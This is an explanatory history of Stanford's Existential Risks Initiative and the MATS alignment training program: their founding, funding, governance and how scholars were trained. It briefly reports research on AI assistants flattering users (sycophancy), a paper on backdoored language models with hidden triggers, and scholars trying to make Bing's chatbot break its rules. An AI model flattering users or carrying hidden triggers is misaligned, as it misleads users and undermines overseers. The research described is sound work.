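# The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative and the MATS alignment training program it started

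## What the Stanford initiative and the MATS program are

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) is a group of faculty and students at Stanford University who teach, hold conferences and support research on threats to humanity's survival. Stephen Luby, a professor of medicine who specialises in infectious disease, and Paul Edwards, who directed the university's program in Science, Technology and Society, launched it with a group of students in May 2020. In late 2021 SERI began a training program for people who wanted to work on AI alignment and needed a supervisor. The organisers named it ML (machine learning) Alignment Theory Scholars, and most people now call it MATS. From the summer of 2022 its scholars gathered in Berkeley. The organisers later dropped the Stanford name, and MATS is now an independent charity, while SERI remains at Stanford.

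### Existential risk, AI alignment and the shortage of supervisors

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of civilisation. SERI grew out of an undergraduate course, "Preventing Human Extinction", which covered four possible causes: nuclear war, climate change, uncontrollable artificial intelligence, and natural or man-made plague. Luby told the student newspaper that in the worst cases short of extinction, the world would lose its science and art, and humanity would be "reduced to being largely illiterate" with no hope of recovery.

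A global catastrophic risk is a risk of worldwide harm, whether or not humanity would recover. A pandemic that kills tens of millions and then ends is a global catastrophic risk but not an existential one. People around SERI often ignored the difference. *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (The Stanford Daily, 2020) defined global catastrophic risks as those that threaten to destroy civilisation or drive the species extinct, which is nearly the definition of an existential risk. It also reported that the course did not count Covid-19, then in its first spring, as a global catastrophic risk.

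AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the aims their designers and users intend. Developers train a system on a signal they can measure, which may not match the aim. They train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, hoping for answers that are true and useful, but people also like to hear that they are right. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, a 2023 paper that MATS features among its fellows' work in *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, tested five leading assistants on four kinds of writing task and found that all of them tended to match the user's views. Human raters, and the models that developers train to imitate them, sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. Researchers who count AI among the existential risks worry about the same mismatch in a far more capable system, which people could no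 longer easily correct. That worry led an initiative on human extinction to run a training program in machine learning.

Around 2020, newcomers to AI safety research had few places to go. Perhaps a few hundred people did technical work in the field full-time, and most university departments had no one who could supervise it. In a call for applications to its second cohort, SERI (2022) described the field as "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers had not yet settled on common questions or methods. A textbook or reading list is a poor substitute for a supervisor in such a field, and the organisers thought that many people learned much faster by working one to one with a mentor. They named mentors' time as the main constraint. They also believed that many capable people stayed out of the field because they lacked the contacts to find a mentor, had no peers to discuss research with, could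 not afford the change, or did not want to take the risk.

These obstacles reinforced each other. Ryan Kidd, who now heads MATS, told Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that much of what researchers know is never published but passes between people who share an office, mostly in the San Francisco Bay Area and London. Living in those places made it easier to meet a mentor, but it took money, which was hard to raise without a mentor's reference.

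SERI offers mentors, so it has a reason to describe a shortage of them, and its account needs some support from elsewhere. The pilot gives a little, since it had a single mentor, Evan Hubinger, and Kidd recalled that its five participants had all come from one introductory reading course. Six years after SERI's launch, there were more programs to choose from, but still few. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a paper that invites mathematicians into the field, recommends only two for finding a first project with a mentor, MATS and SPAR, a remote program for supervised alignment research. Kidd mentioned several more, including Astra and Pivotal.

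### The organisations

Stanford placed SERI in its Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), a security-studies centre within the Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies. Founders Pledge's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, a 2021 assessment for donors, recommended SERI partly because it was based there. Condoleezza Rice, later secretary of state, began her career with a CISAC fellowship, and Colin Kahl, the centre's co-director, had just left for a senior post in the Pentagon. SERI's launch partners included CISAC, Edwards's program, Stanford Global Health and the local effective altruism community.

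Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Many early organisers came from its student groups. Kuhan Jeyapragasan, president of the Stanford group, helped to design SERI's summer fellowship, a paid research scheme for undergraduates that is separate from MATS but has the same sponsor. He told the Daily that concern about extinction follows naturally from effective altruist thought, since many in the movement want above all to ensure the long-run future goes well. MATS also had links to the movement. Kidd had run an effective altruism group at his university in Australia for several years, and effective altruists in Cambridge, England, ran the course from which the MATS pilot drew its participants.

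Open Philanthropy was the main funder of both SERI and MATS. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Its founding partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and it reports having helped the couple give away more than $4 billion. It began funding AI safety in 2015.

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is a nonprofit that received and spent grants on behalf of university groups. Despite its name, it is not part of the University of California, Berkeley. People often confuse the similar names "SERI" and "BERI" because both appear in the grant for the second MATS cohort. SERI ran the program, and Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program* lists BERI as the recipient.

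MATS is now much larger than the Stanford pilot. According to its website, 631 people have taken part since late 2021, and participants spend twelve weeks doing research under a mentor at offices in Berkeley or London. MATS (2026) announced a move to three cohorts, or intakes of participants, a year. For most of its history MATS called participants "scholars", while SERI used "fellow" for the undergraduates in its summer program. MATS has recently started using "fellow" too.

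### A short chronology

- May 2020: Luby, Edwards and a group of students launch SERI at Stanford.
- Late 2021: SERI starts the MATS pilot, with Hubinger as the only mentor.
- Summer 2022: the second cohort of scholars meets in Berkeley.
- October 2022: SERI takes applications for a third cohort.
- From mid-2023: the organisers drop the Stanford name.
- 2026: MATS operates as an independent charity in Berkeley and London, and SERI holds its latest symposium at Stanford.

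The fifth line is the least exact. Among the forum posts that link to SERI's 2022 call, job advertisements from May and June 2023 still use the name "SERI MATS", while one from October 2024 uses "MATS". Control of the program may also have changed earlier or later than the name.

### What the departure might show

MATS began under Stanford's name, grew into one of the main ways into alignment research, and ended up outside the university. This could be read as a sign that Stanford had little influence over safety work, since a university with firm control of a successful program might be expected to keep it.

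But the inference from MATS's departure also depends on three assumptions. The first is that Stanford had some control over the program at the start. If the organisers only borrowed the university's name, "departure" is a misleading word for what happened. The second is that the looseness of the tie affected the outcome. Hubinger's fellow researchers were concentrated in Berkeley, and a program built around mentors might have moved towards them even if Stanford had kept firm control. Universities also sometimes let a project go on purpose, because it has outgrown them or because a charity can hire and spend more quickly. The third is that MATS is a fair sample of Stanford's safety work, but SERI, which started it, never left. SERI's 2026 symposium brought together speakers on AI, nuclear weapons and biological defence as a CISAC event, and the Luby Lab's *Existential Risks* page still lists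 SERI as a partner.

Institutional hold here means the degree to which a university employs the people, receives the money, provides the space and governs the work.

People's ties to an institution depend on who signs their contracts and pays their salaries, and these arrangements differed even within SERI. Luby was a professor of medicine. Edwards, the other director, was a senior research scholar at CISAC. Stanford employed him, but he did not have tenure, and his work depended on grants and gifts that had to be renewed. Founders Pledge suggested that donors give $100,000 a year towards his salary. The student organisers' ties were looser still, since students eventually graduate.

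A university's control over a program's funding depends on whether it receives the grants itself, which gives it a say over how staff spend them. Outside funding alone isn't a sign of weak control, since American universities do a large part of their research on outside grants. Open Philanthropy supported the second MATS cohort through BERI and, according to a separate Open Philanthropy page, the third through AI Safety Support, both outside Stanford.

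Space covers offices, classrooms and housing. SERI offered its 2022 scholars office space and housing in Berkeley. Space is the easiest of the four to observe and perhaps to overrate, because a university can run a program away from its own campus.

Governance is the power to appoint and remove leaders, choose mentors, set rules and close the program down. It matters most to the question of control and is the hardest part for outsiders to see, but the present arrangements are fairly clear. The MATS staff and leadership page lists a board member from Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, and no Stanford office or appointee in a governing role. Kidd did alignment research for SERI before he ran MATS, and his co-founder Christian Smith studied at Stanford, but these personal connections give the university no authority over the program.

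One of the four parts can be strong while another is weak, so a single verdict of "strong" or "weak" would hide the differences between them. The university's name is not one of the four, because a university can lend its name to work that it neither funds nor directs. The name can still help the borrower a lot. Founders Pledge argued that CISAC and Stanford gave SERI credibility and the ability to bring important people together, and it cited the speakers at SERI's first conference as evidence.

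### The evidence and its authors

The record consists of Stanford's own web pages, the program's announcements, grant pages, interviews and press reports, surveys with counts of alumni careers, and comparisons of Stanford with other universities. Organisers or their funders wrote most of it. SERI wrote the calls for applications, and MATS compiles the figures on its own alumni. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, the page that explains its $1.5 million grant to SERI, includes a note that SERI staff reviewed the text before publication.

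A less obvious problem is that sources that look separate are often connected. Founders Pledge based its recommendation on Open Philanthropy's research and disclosed that it had received Open Philanthropy grants itself. The EA Forum's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, which gives the exact launch date of 15 May 2020, is an entry in a wiki that the effective altruism community maintains. When three such documents agree that SERI was promising, their agreement is closer to one opinion than to three. The student newspaper is more independent, though its article drew on interviews with the founders, and the editors amended it two days later, partly to make clear that Jeyapragasan had not connected the professors with Open Philanthropy's money. Haimes, who described himself as sceptical of the field, pressed Kidd on whether MATS chose its mentors to please its funder, but Kidd's answers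 are still a founder's recollections.

Authors with a stake in a program can still be reliable on some points. A funder has little reason to misstate which organisation it paid, and organisers who want applicants to turn up will give the right city. Claims about quality and influence deserve more suspicion, and omissions are the hardest to interpret. The menu of SERI's website, for instance, lists the symposia, the courses and the summer fellowships of 2020 and 2021, but not MATS. Stanford's staff may never have regarded the program as theirs, or someone may have removed the entry after the program left.

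## The university's own record: a course, a summer fellowship and a conference series

Most of what SERI's website lists goes back to a single first-year course. According to The Stanford Daily's *THINK 65 examines paths to human extinction* (2020), Stephen Luby began thinking about human extinction because of his childhood in Omaha, Nebraska, where he lived by an air command base and believed that Soviet missiles could easily destroy it. His interest in the subject led him towards infectious disease in medical school. According to Stanford's *What's likely to cause human extinction*, he argued in a 2019 lecture that universities might be the best place to work on the problem. He said that governments think in the short term, charities have little money and companies have no incentive to protect humanity, whereas a university has experts in many fields and young people with fresh ideas.

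In the summer of 2017 Luby emailed Paul Edwards, whom he had never met, and proposed that they teach a course together. Stanford had just hired Edwards, who was still living in Ann Arbor, Michigan. He agreed within half an hour. Edwards had worked on climate change for thirty years, and before that on the role of computers in nuclear war. Between them the two professors knew a good deal about pandemics, climate and nuclear weapons, but neither specialised in AI, the other threat the course covered.

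The two professors first taught "Preventing Human Extinction" in spring 2019. They expected 40 students and got almost 100, according to Stanford News' *Stanford course on human extinction and cognitive biases strikes a chord* (2020). The course belonged to Thinking Matters, a set of classes from which every first-year student had to choose one. Five teaching fellows led its discussion sections in 2020. Stanford had more control over the course than over anything else they started together, since it employed the teachers, awarded the credit and supplied the students.

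*Preventing Human Extinction* (Edwards and Luby, 2020), the syllabus for that spring, scheduled 19 lectures, with two each on pandemics, nuclear war, environmental damage and AI. The other eleven dealt mostly with why people neglect such threats and what they could do about them. The professors taught, for instance, that people judge a danger by how easily an example comes to mind, which is a poor guide to events that have never happened. They also preferred "silver buckshot", meaning many partial remedies, to a single silver bullet.

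Luby gave both AI lectures. The first covered the risks from existing narrow systems, the prospects for more general ones and whether an AI can have goals. A week later, the second covered what a superintelligent system might do and how little chance people would have to learn from experience with one. The second lecture comes close to the central worry in AI alignment, that people may not get to correct a system after it has gone wrong. But the readings were an article on autonomous weapons, another on China's ambitions in AI, and parts of *Life 3.0*, a popular book by the physicist Max Tegmark. The course gave students reasons to do alignment research without teaching them how, which was reasonable for a first-year class. At least one student, Vinjai Vale, told Stanford News that the course had led to his interest in both the technical and the regulatory problems of AI.

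### The student group and the launch of May 2020

Kuhan Jeyapragasan began running the Stanford effective altruism group in September 2019, on a grant that paid for 20 hours of organising a week. He described this period in 2022 on a podcast from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity within the movement. Luby told The Stanford Daily in May 2020 that "someone at Effective Altruism, maybe Kuhan" had contacted him, as had Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy gave its first support in December 2019, five months before SERI became public.

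Accounts of who founded SERI differ. In June 2020 The Stanford Daily reported that it came out of the course and involved about twenty undergraduates, some of them former students of Luby and Edwards and others members of the effective altruism group. Stanford EA's *Meet the Team* credits Jeyapragasan and the group's members with founding SERI and incubating MATS. Stanford EA wrote that page to recruit new members, and it still has unfinished entries headed "Alumni Name", so it is not a careful history. The two versions are compatible on most points. The professors supplied a popular course, university posts and an institutional home, and the students did much of the organising. Jeyapragasan told 80,000 Hours that the students who set up the summer program had mostly been in the movement for about a year.

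SERI announced two activities for its first months, a speaker series and paid summer projects for undergraduates. It also hoped to connect its work to "Catastrophic Risks and Solutions", a new track in Edwards's degree program that also covered smaller disasters, such as a large Bay Area earthquake or a campaign of genocide. These plans did not give AI priority. Jeyapragasan later said SERI had a "pretty open-ended" mandate to promote education and research on existential risk at Stanford, and that the organisers worked out the rest as they went.

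### How the summer fellowship worked

Applicants started with a proposal of under 500 words. In a guide written after the first summer, SERI asked for a research question, a method, an argument that the project would lower the risk of a global catastrophe, and the applicant's main doubts. SERI selected mainly on the argument about risk. It wanted projects that would make extinction or permanent collapse less likely, even very slightly, and warned that it rejected many that were merely on a related subject. Its scope included a study of the worst outcomes of solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight) but not a study of climate change and health in California.

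Proposals also had to be small enough to finish in ten weeks. The organisers told applicants that this was not enough time to work out how humanity should govern all of AI. They approved of a plan to build simple models of bargaining in an international crisis, but thought the question of which government policies would best reduce pandemic risk was too broad.

Each student worked with a mentor, who could be a faculty member, a postdoctoral researcher or someone from industry. It is unclear how the 2020 students found theirs. The Daily reported on 20 May that applicants had to find a mentor themselves, but on 1 June that SERI matched them with one. Both could be true if the organisers helped applicants who had no mentor. In either case, the student proposed the question and the mentor advised on it, whereas in MATS the mentors would later choose the scholars. By 2025 SERI was promising students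 weekly advice from their mentors.

The research lasted ten weeks, and because of the pandemic the first fellows worked remotely, from 22 June to 28 August 2020. The stipend was $7,500. Open Philanthropy paid for between 10 and 20 projects, but Jeyapragasan spoke of scores of detailed applications, and the Daily reported that accepting them all would have cost millions of dollars. Two million dollars would pay for more than 260 projects at $7,500 each, so either there were more applications than "scores" suggests or the estimate included other costs.

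Founders Pledge reported in 2021 that SERI hosted its summer fellowship jointly with researchers from the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre for the study of long-term risks that closed in 2024. Founders Pledge did not explain what the Oxford researchers contributed. The institute also ran a separate summer fellowship. According to *Review of FHI’s Summer Research Fellowship 2020*, that program took 27 people for six weeks, from about 300 applicants who ranged from undergraduates to postdoctoral researchers.

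SERI seems to have narrowed eligibility for its summer fellowship. The 2020 stipends were for undergraduates. Jeyapragasan described the 2021 round as one of the largest internship programs. In spring 2022 he presented the third round as an opportunity for "people interested in existential risk research" and did not mention Stanford. For 2025 SERI announced that the fellowship was "currently only open to Stanford students". The word "currently" suggests that the rule was recent or temporary, but SERI kept the rule for the following year.

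In summer 2026 CISAC still listed the fellowship for Stanford undergraduates and master's students, who had to be on campus full-time. They would get $8,000, a workspace in Encina Hall and a weekly seminar, and would finish with a poster and a presentation. The stipend had risen by less than 7 per cent in six years, well behind American inflation. CISAC gave the dates as 22 June to 28 August 2025, but the year must be a mistake for 2026, since 22 June was a Sunday in 2025 and a Monday in 2026. A notice to administrators on the listing shows 164 active applications. If CISAC reused the previous year's listing, as the wrong date suggests, some of those may be a year old.

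By 2026, Stanford had more control over the fellowship than at the start. The program had been remote, with an Oxford partner, but Stanford now supplied its students, desks and administration. Over the same years, MATS was becoming more independent of the university.

### Sorting the projects

The fellows' projects roughly indicate how much SERI concentrated on AI. SERI's *Summer 2021 Undergraduate Research Fellowship* lists nine featured projects, with the longer titles shortened here.

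| Featured project, 2021 | Risk area | About AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling a Global Outbreak of H5N1 | Pandemics | No |
| Biosafety and Biosecurity of Engineered Microbial Consortia | Biotechnology | No |
| South-Asian Nuclear Risk | Nuclear war | No |
| Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios | Nuclear winter or a similar disaster | No |
| Novel Ecosystems | Environment | No |
| China's National-Team Approach to AI Policy Making | AI | Yes, policy |
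| Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning | AI | Yes, technical |
| Learning to Give Advice from User Feedback in the Wild | Probably AI | Probably, technical |
| Self-Enforcing Treaties Reduce Risk from Technology Races | Arms races in technology | Perhaps, policy |

Two of the nine on the list are certainly about AI and two more may be, so a reasonable guess is three, or a third. One is certainly technical and a second probably is.

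The technical project that is easiest to identify is on inverse reinforcement learning, which is clearly connected to alignment. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer specifies a reward and the system learns to behave in ways that earn it. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes someone's behavior and infers what reward that person is pursuing. The method appeals to alignment researchers because people often find it easier to show what they want than to write it down. It gets harder when the person demonstrating makes mistakes, since the system may take an error for a preference, and when several agents act at once. The project's full title covers both difficulties.

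Titles are weak evidence of what the projects were about, however. "Learning to Give Advice from User Feedback in the Wild" could describe work on a helpful and honest assistant or an ordinary problem in product design, and nothing in it suggests a catastrophe. The treaty project might have concerned AI, biological weapons or any technology that states compete over. With nine projects, moving one into or out of the AI category changes AI's share by 11 percentage points.

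If the 2021 program was as large as Jeyapragasan said, the nine listed projects were only some of the total, and SERI chose which ones to feature. It may have preferred finished, presentable projects or tried to include something on each risk. An organiser showing off an interdisciplinary program would aim for an even spread across topics, so the list is weak evidence of which topics most fellows worked on.

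The first summer's projects are harder to sort by topic. The applications that Jeyapragasan described in 2020 concerned nuclear policy, bioengineering and especially climate change. Founders Pledge, writing in 2021, named two past projects that were therefore probably from that summer. One studied the "nuclear hotline", and the other tried to forecast AI takeoff speeds, meaning how quickly AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The AI project was about forecasting, not machine learning, and two projects are too few to estimate what share of that summer's work concerned AI.

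Of the 27 fellows in Oxford's own fellowship in 2020, about 13 worked on AI governance and three on technical AI safety, together nearly 60 per cent. AI projects made up 44 per cent of SERI's featured projects in 2021, even counting the doubtful titles. SERI focused less on AI than its closest partner did, and neither program had many people doing the technical research that MATS would specialise in.

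### The people on the payroll

In 2021, Founders Pledge asked donors to fund Edwards's salary and a postdoctoral fellow at CISAC, which sought about $100,000 a year for the post. The fellow would do research on existential risk and teach one or two undergraduate courses. A year after its launch, SERI had two professors with other duties, a group of students, and no money for the postdoctoral post.

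By spring 2022 Stanford had hired Jeyapragasan as SERI's program director, its only full-time employee. Luby and Edwards taught the course, set the general strategy and dealt with administration, and student organisers did most of the rest. Jeyapragasan expected to hire more staff soon, and SERI had just run a recruitment round for postdoctoral researchers. His job gave SERI a formal but weak tie to the university, and it didn't last. He now works at Civitech on strengthening democracy, according to Stanford EA. Luby remained co-director, and Stanford's *Our People* lists him with that title among the faculty of the Stanford Center for AI Safety, a separate body.

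The postdoctoral posts did go ahead. Stanford STS, Edwards's program, advertised two-year appointments split equally between research and teaching. The Society for Social Studies of Science (4S), an academic association, carried a different and perhaps later version. *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Postdoc Opportunities* (2023) described posts starting in September 2024, with 70 per cent of the time for research. Both versions tied the researcher to the university through teaching, which MATS has never required of its scholars.

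SERI's researchers worked in different fields. Dan Zimmer, an affiliate of CISAC and SERI according to Futurized's *Dan Zimmer* (2024), is a historian of ideas about extinction. He traces how arguments over nuclear fallout in the 1950s turned into arguments over global warming and nuclear winter, and then into the formal study of existential risk in the early 2000s. Max Lamparth works on AI safety, and Stanford Brainstorm's *People* describes him as a postdoctoral fellow of CISAC, the Center for AI Safety and SERI. His joint post is the clearest case of technical AI safety work under SERI's name at Stanford itself.

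### Conferences and cascading risks

SERI held its first conference on 17 and 18 April 2021. The speakers included Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley, and Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the New START nuclear treaty for the United States. The 2021 and 2022 conferences were online and open to people anywhere. Attendees could message each other and arrange meetings, and SERI sent out copies of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk. Jeyapragasan thought the 2021 event did much to inspire a sister organisation at Cambridge, the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative. This is plausible but hard to check, because effective altruists at the two universities were already working together.

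SERI published proceedings for its 2023 and 2024 conferences, as academic societies do, and has called the event a symposium since 2025. The 2025 theme was how global problems interact with the policies meant to solve them, and SERI described the speakers as experts from across the Bay Area.

The theme continued SERI's research on cascading risks, which had come to occupy much of its output. In a cascading risk, a failure in one system sets off failures in others, as when a drought leads to a financial crisis and the crisis to a war. The title of the 2023 proceedings begins "Intersections, Reinforcements, Cascades", and SERI's website also lists a Stanford Cascading Risk Study and a set of extinction scenarios for 2075. Trond Arne Undheim, who hosts the *Futurized* podcast, wrote several of the papers. According to Luby Lab's list of selected publications, he catalogued 36 early forms of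 cascade in one paper and, in another with a co-author, built scenarios that combine AI, climate, synthetic biology and financial markets.

People who study cascades treat AI as one source of stress among several and are mainly interested in how it affects the others. Alignment researchers ask the narrower question of how to make a particular system pursue the intended aim. The two kinds of work require different skills and share few methods.

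### The place of AI alignment

AI was always among SERI's subjects, but nothing that Stanford or SERI published about its work on campus suggests that alignment was ever its main focus. SERI's symposium at Stanford on 3 April 2026, for example, had eight sessions between the opening remarks and the closing session, lasting five and a quarter hours in all. Two of them had AI in the title, one on geopolitics and one on effects on society, and they took up 90 minutes, or 29 per cent of the time. The geopolitics session included Colin Kahl, who had returned to Stanford after working at the Pentagon. Russell, who researches how to keep AI under human control, opened the day with a half-hour talk on emerging technology and existential risk. If all of his talk counts as AI, the share rises to 38 per cent. Eight of the 18 speakers worked for Stanford, including its Hoover Institution, and none came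 from MATS or a large AI laboratory.

The publications deal with AI more than the conference does, but rarely with alignment. Of the 14 that Luby Lab selected for 2024 and 2025, six have AI or language models in their titles. Two of the six concern military use, and one compares the threat from AI with nuclear winter. Only one, by Lamparth and Anka Reuel, deals with the inner workings of a model. It concerns "backdoored" language models, in which someone has planted a hidden trigger for unwanted behaviour. Some of the 14 have little to do with SERI's subject, such as a study of adolescents' mental health after flooding in Bangladesh. Luby Lab's list of the existential risks that SERI works on includes nuclear war, pandemics, bioterrorism and climate change, but not AI. The omission is surprising for an organisation built around AI, but it is probably an oversight, because SERI's announcements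 for 2026 include AI.

SERI's students took more interest in alignment than these lists suggest. In 2021 they ran an introductory reading group on AI safety, alongside groups on biosecurity, the social sciences and *The Precipice*. Some also helped write the curriculum for AGI Safety Fundamentals, a reading course, and run it with effective altruists in Cambridge, England. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with a human range of abilities. The MATS pilot drew its participants from this course, so they came through SERI's student organisers and their friends in Cambridge rather than through Luby and Edwards's class or the summer fellowship.

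Jeyapragasan's 2022 interview with Rob Wiblin supports this reading. It took place a few weeks before the summer fellowship began, and the second MATS cohort was due in Berkeley that same summer. When Wiblin asked what programs SERI operated, Jeyapragasan named the fellowship, the conference, the Cambridge course, the postdoctoral posts, the professors' class and SERI's help for new student groups, but not MATS. He was speaking off the cuff to an audience of student organisers and may simply have left it out. But he was the only person Stanford employed full-time to run SERI, and if MATS had been a large part of his job, it would be odd for him not to mention it.

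## The program's announcements: how MATS chose, trained and housed its scholars

Ryan Kidd, Victor Warlop and Oliver Zhang wrote the call for MATS applicants that SERI published in April 2022. In *SERI MATS Program*, Kidd, Warlop and Smith (2022) invited applications for the following winter. None of the three people who ran SERI's other programs signed these calls. All four writers were recruiting on forums where alignment researchers publish informal work, so they went into detail about dates, money and selection. They had little reason to explain how the program related to Stanford.

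### The pilot

In autumn 2021 the organisers of the pilot asked the mentors of AGI Safety Fundamentals, the Cambridge reading course, to recommend promising participants, and then interviewed the people recommended. They did not advertise the pilot. The people they chose began a paid six-week trial at ten hours a week.

Evan Hubinger supplied the reading list and picked a set of existing research posts. Each participant signed up to distil one post, which meant explaining it more clearly than the original did, and to expand on it. The exercise suited people who had just finished a reading course because it tested whether they understood an idea and could add to it, but didn't require them to find their own research question.

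LessWrong, a forum where much alignment research first appears, has a list of posts connected with the program, titled *MATS Program*. Four of them date from 7 to 17 December 2021, the period in which the organisers planned to publish the distillations. The forum estimates that they take between 16 and 42 minutes each to read. One applied neuroscience to alignment. Another dealt with systems that change the data they will later receive, as a video service does when its recommendations alter its viewers' tastes.

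Hubinger read each post and decided whether its author could go on to two months of research, though the organisers also asked the forum's readers for votes and comments. Scholars he accepted chose a problem from another of his lists, alone or in teams. The organisers also invited researchers Hubinger knew to take on a participant.

The size of the pilot is unclear. The organisers expected 10 to 15 posts, one from each participant, but Kidd, himself a participant, told Into AI Safety that the pilot "ended up being five different individuals". Most likely, 10 to 15 people did the trial and five went on to the research stage, so Hubinger passed between a third and a half of them. Many participants may instead have dropped out at the last moment, and Kidd may have been counting everyone who finished. But his count of five is probably too low. Four people wrote the December posts, Kidd was a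 fifth participant, and Vivek Hebbar, whose February 2022 post is also on the LessWrong list, was probably a sixth.

Kidd described the pilot as "pretty informal". While taking part, he visited Berkeley and told the organisers how he would run the program, and they invited him to help with the next one. Zhang left to found the Center for AI Safety with the researcher Dan Hendrycks, and Christian Smith joined Kidd soon afterwards. Kidd was leading the program within a year.

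### One summer, from application to Berkeley

Anyone could apply to the second cohort. SERI wanted people who had done some technical research, strongly wanted a career in alignment, and knew the field about as well as someone who had finished the Cambridge course. It named six mentors and asked each to write questions that would pick out people they would be happy to supervise. Applicants could choose several mentors but had to answer each one's questions.

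Daniel Paleka, whom SERI accepted, published his application essays unedited in *My SERI MATS Application* (2022). Applicants wrote short essays on open-ended problems in safety research. Paleka wrote his in a single pass and hoped that publishing them would help future applicants who were anxious about writing.

SERI opened applications in late April, moved the deadline from 15 to 22 May and promised results by 27 May. The results seem to have come slightly late, since one applicant asked on the forum where they were and then reported being accepted. The program began on 6 June, so successful applicants had about ten days' notice.

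One of them, Johannes Treutlein, worked under Hubinger, who was then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. According to SERI's timetable, scholars spent the first four weeks reading and discussing at home for about ten hours a week. They then did a two-week "research sprint" with a mentor, from 4 to 15 July, to see whether the two worked well together. Treutlein published a post about training goals for language models on 18 July, the Monday after the sprint ended. LessWrong lists nine MATS posts by eight people between 15 and 19 July, and one is explicitly a distillation of Hubinger's work. At least in Hubinger's group, the sprint seems to have ended with a written test much like the pilot's.

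Scholars who passed then spent eight weeks in Berkeley, from 25 July to 16 September. MATS's *Johannes Treutlein* credits the program with Treutlein's part in a paper that Hubinger led, on the risks of using AI systems that predict rather than act.

A scholar received $6,000 for completing the reading and the sprint, and another $16,000 at the end of the stay in Berkeley. SERI also covered housing, office space and events with local researchers. The Berkeley stipend came to $2,000 a week, while Stanford undergraduates in SERI's first summer fellowship received $750 a week without free housing. The higher stipend makes sense if SERI was trying to draw graduates and young researchers away from paid work. But scholars were paid only after completing each stage, which is less helpful to someone without savings.

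Mentors had a lot of freedom in the weeks in between. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, used his group to test ideas about training scientists, which he described in *MATS Models* (2022). He put his scholars in teams of three, each with a theorist, an experimentalist and a "distillitator". The distillitator, a term he borrowed from Eli Tyre, draws out the theorist's ideas by asking questions and then writes them up. He reasoned that few people are good at more than one of these jobs, and that when more than three people work on a problem, someone ends up just watching.

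Wentworth also ran exercises. In one, a scholar explained an argument while a partner kept interrupting to ask for concrete examples. In another, scholars read a famous paper, such as one of Einstein's from 1905, and took notes only on how the author had written it. He was trying these methods for the first time that summer. Participants told him that the exercises were valuable, but he said he didn't know whether the skills would last.

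### What later cohorts changed

For winter 2022–23, the organisers adjusted the program but kept its basic design of reading at home followed by two months in Berkeley. They planned six weeks of training at 10 to 20 hours a week, then eight full-time weeks in Berkeley from 3 January. Scholars began on a topic their mentor had chosen, and the organisers expected them to find their own direction over time. Applicants could submit an independent proposal instead of choosing a mentor's topic, but the organisers warned that this route would probably be more selective.

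That winter the organisers also hired a Scholar Support team, which met scholars one to one to help them plan and work through problems that had stalled their research. The scholars formed study groups on linear algebra and interpretability (the study of what happens inside an AI model) and gave short talks every week. They also spent some of their time in the office trying to get Microsoft's new Bing chatbot to break its rules.

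The organisers made the second half of the training full-time for summer 2023. *SERI MATS* (2023), their call for that cohort, promised a shared office, communal housing and a full-time community manager.

### The theory of change

The April 2022 call included a "theory of change", an explanation of how the program was meant to achieve its goal. SERI's main claims were that mentors' time was the limiting factor, that the program should support many research agendas in case some failed, and that rejecting a strong applicant was better than admitting a weak one.

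The organisers had good reason to make the first claim in 2022, after a pilot that depended on one man. By MATS's own count, seven mentors supervised 31 scholars that summer, more than four each, and 17 mentors supervised 58 the following winter, a little over three each. The organisers said that a mentor would meet each scholar for one to two hours a week, so four scholars would take four to eight hours. That is a lot for a researcher with a full-time job, and SERI hoped that scholars would make up for some of the time by working as research assistants on the mentor's own agenda.

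But some of what mentors provide can come from other people. Wentworth's scholars did most of his exercises in pairs or small groups, though he found that one, on designing quick experiments, relied heavily on his feedback. Kidd wrote in *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns* (2023) that support staff were useful partly because they did not evaluate the scholars, so scholars would bring staff problems they would hide from a mentor.

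Kidd's more recent figures make the claim harder to defend. He told Into AI Safety that 275 people had applied to be mentors for a single summer and that MATS had rejected about 80 per cent of them. He thought at least 100 of those rejected were good enough, and he passed their names to other programs. In the same interview, he still called mentorship the main bottleneck in AI safety. He could be right about the field as a whole, particularly if the best mentors are much better than the rest, but MATS itself must now be limited by something else, such as money, office space or staff.

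The second claim was that the program should "decorrelate failure" by supporting many agendas, since nobody yet knew which would work. If each agenda has a 90 per cent chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that six agendas all fail is 0.9 to the sixth power, or 53 per cent, and with 17 agendas it falls to 17 per cent. But if all 17 rest on the same assumption and so succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 90 per cent. The benefit therefore depends on how different the agendas are, and adding mentors does not guarantee that they differ.

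Kidd's way of choosing the 2022 mentors did not guarantee a range of views. He told Into AI Safety that he mostly picked people whose writing had influenced him, or who were around the Lightcone offices in Berkeley, where he was working. A person's favourite authors tend to agree with each other, and so do people who share an office. He came to think of this as "a very arbitrary way" to shape the future of the field, and MATS now asks about 30 expert advisers to review the applicants. The advisers know more than Kidd did in 2022, when he was a recent physics graduate, but they may also share assumptions, since he built the original committee from experts whom the program's main funder consulted.

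MATS has tried to correct for this by reserving some places for unusual agendas. Even so, *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that 52 per cent of the scholars' presentations in that later cohort featured interpretability. Those projects could differ a good deal, but they all depend on researchers being able to understand a model's internal workings. If that proves impossible for the most capable systems, about half of the cohort's work would lose much of its value.

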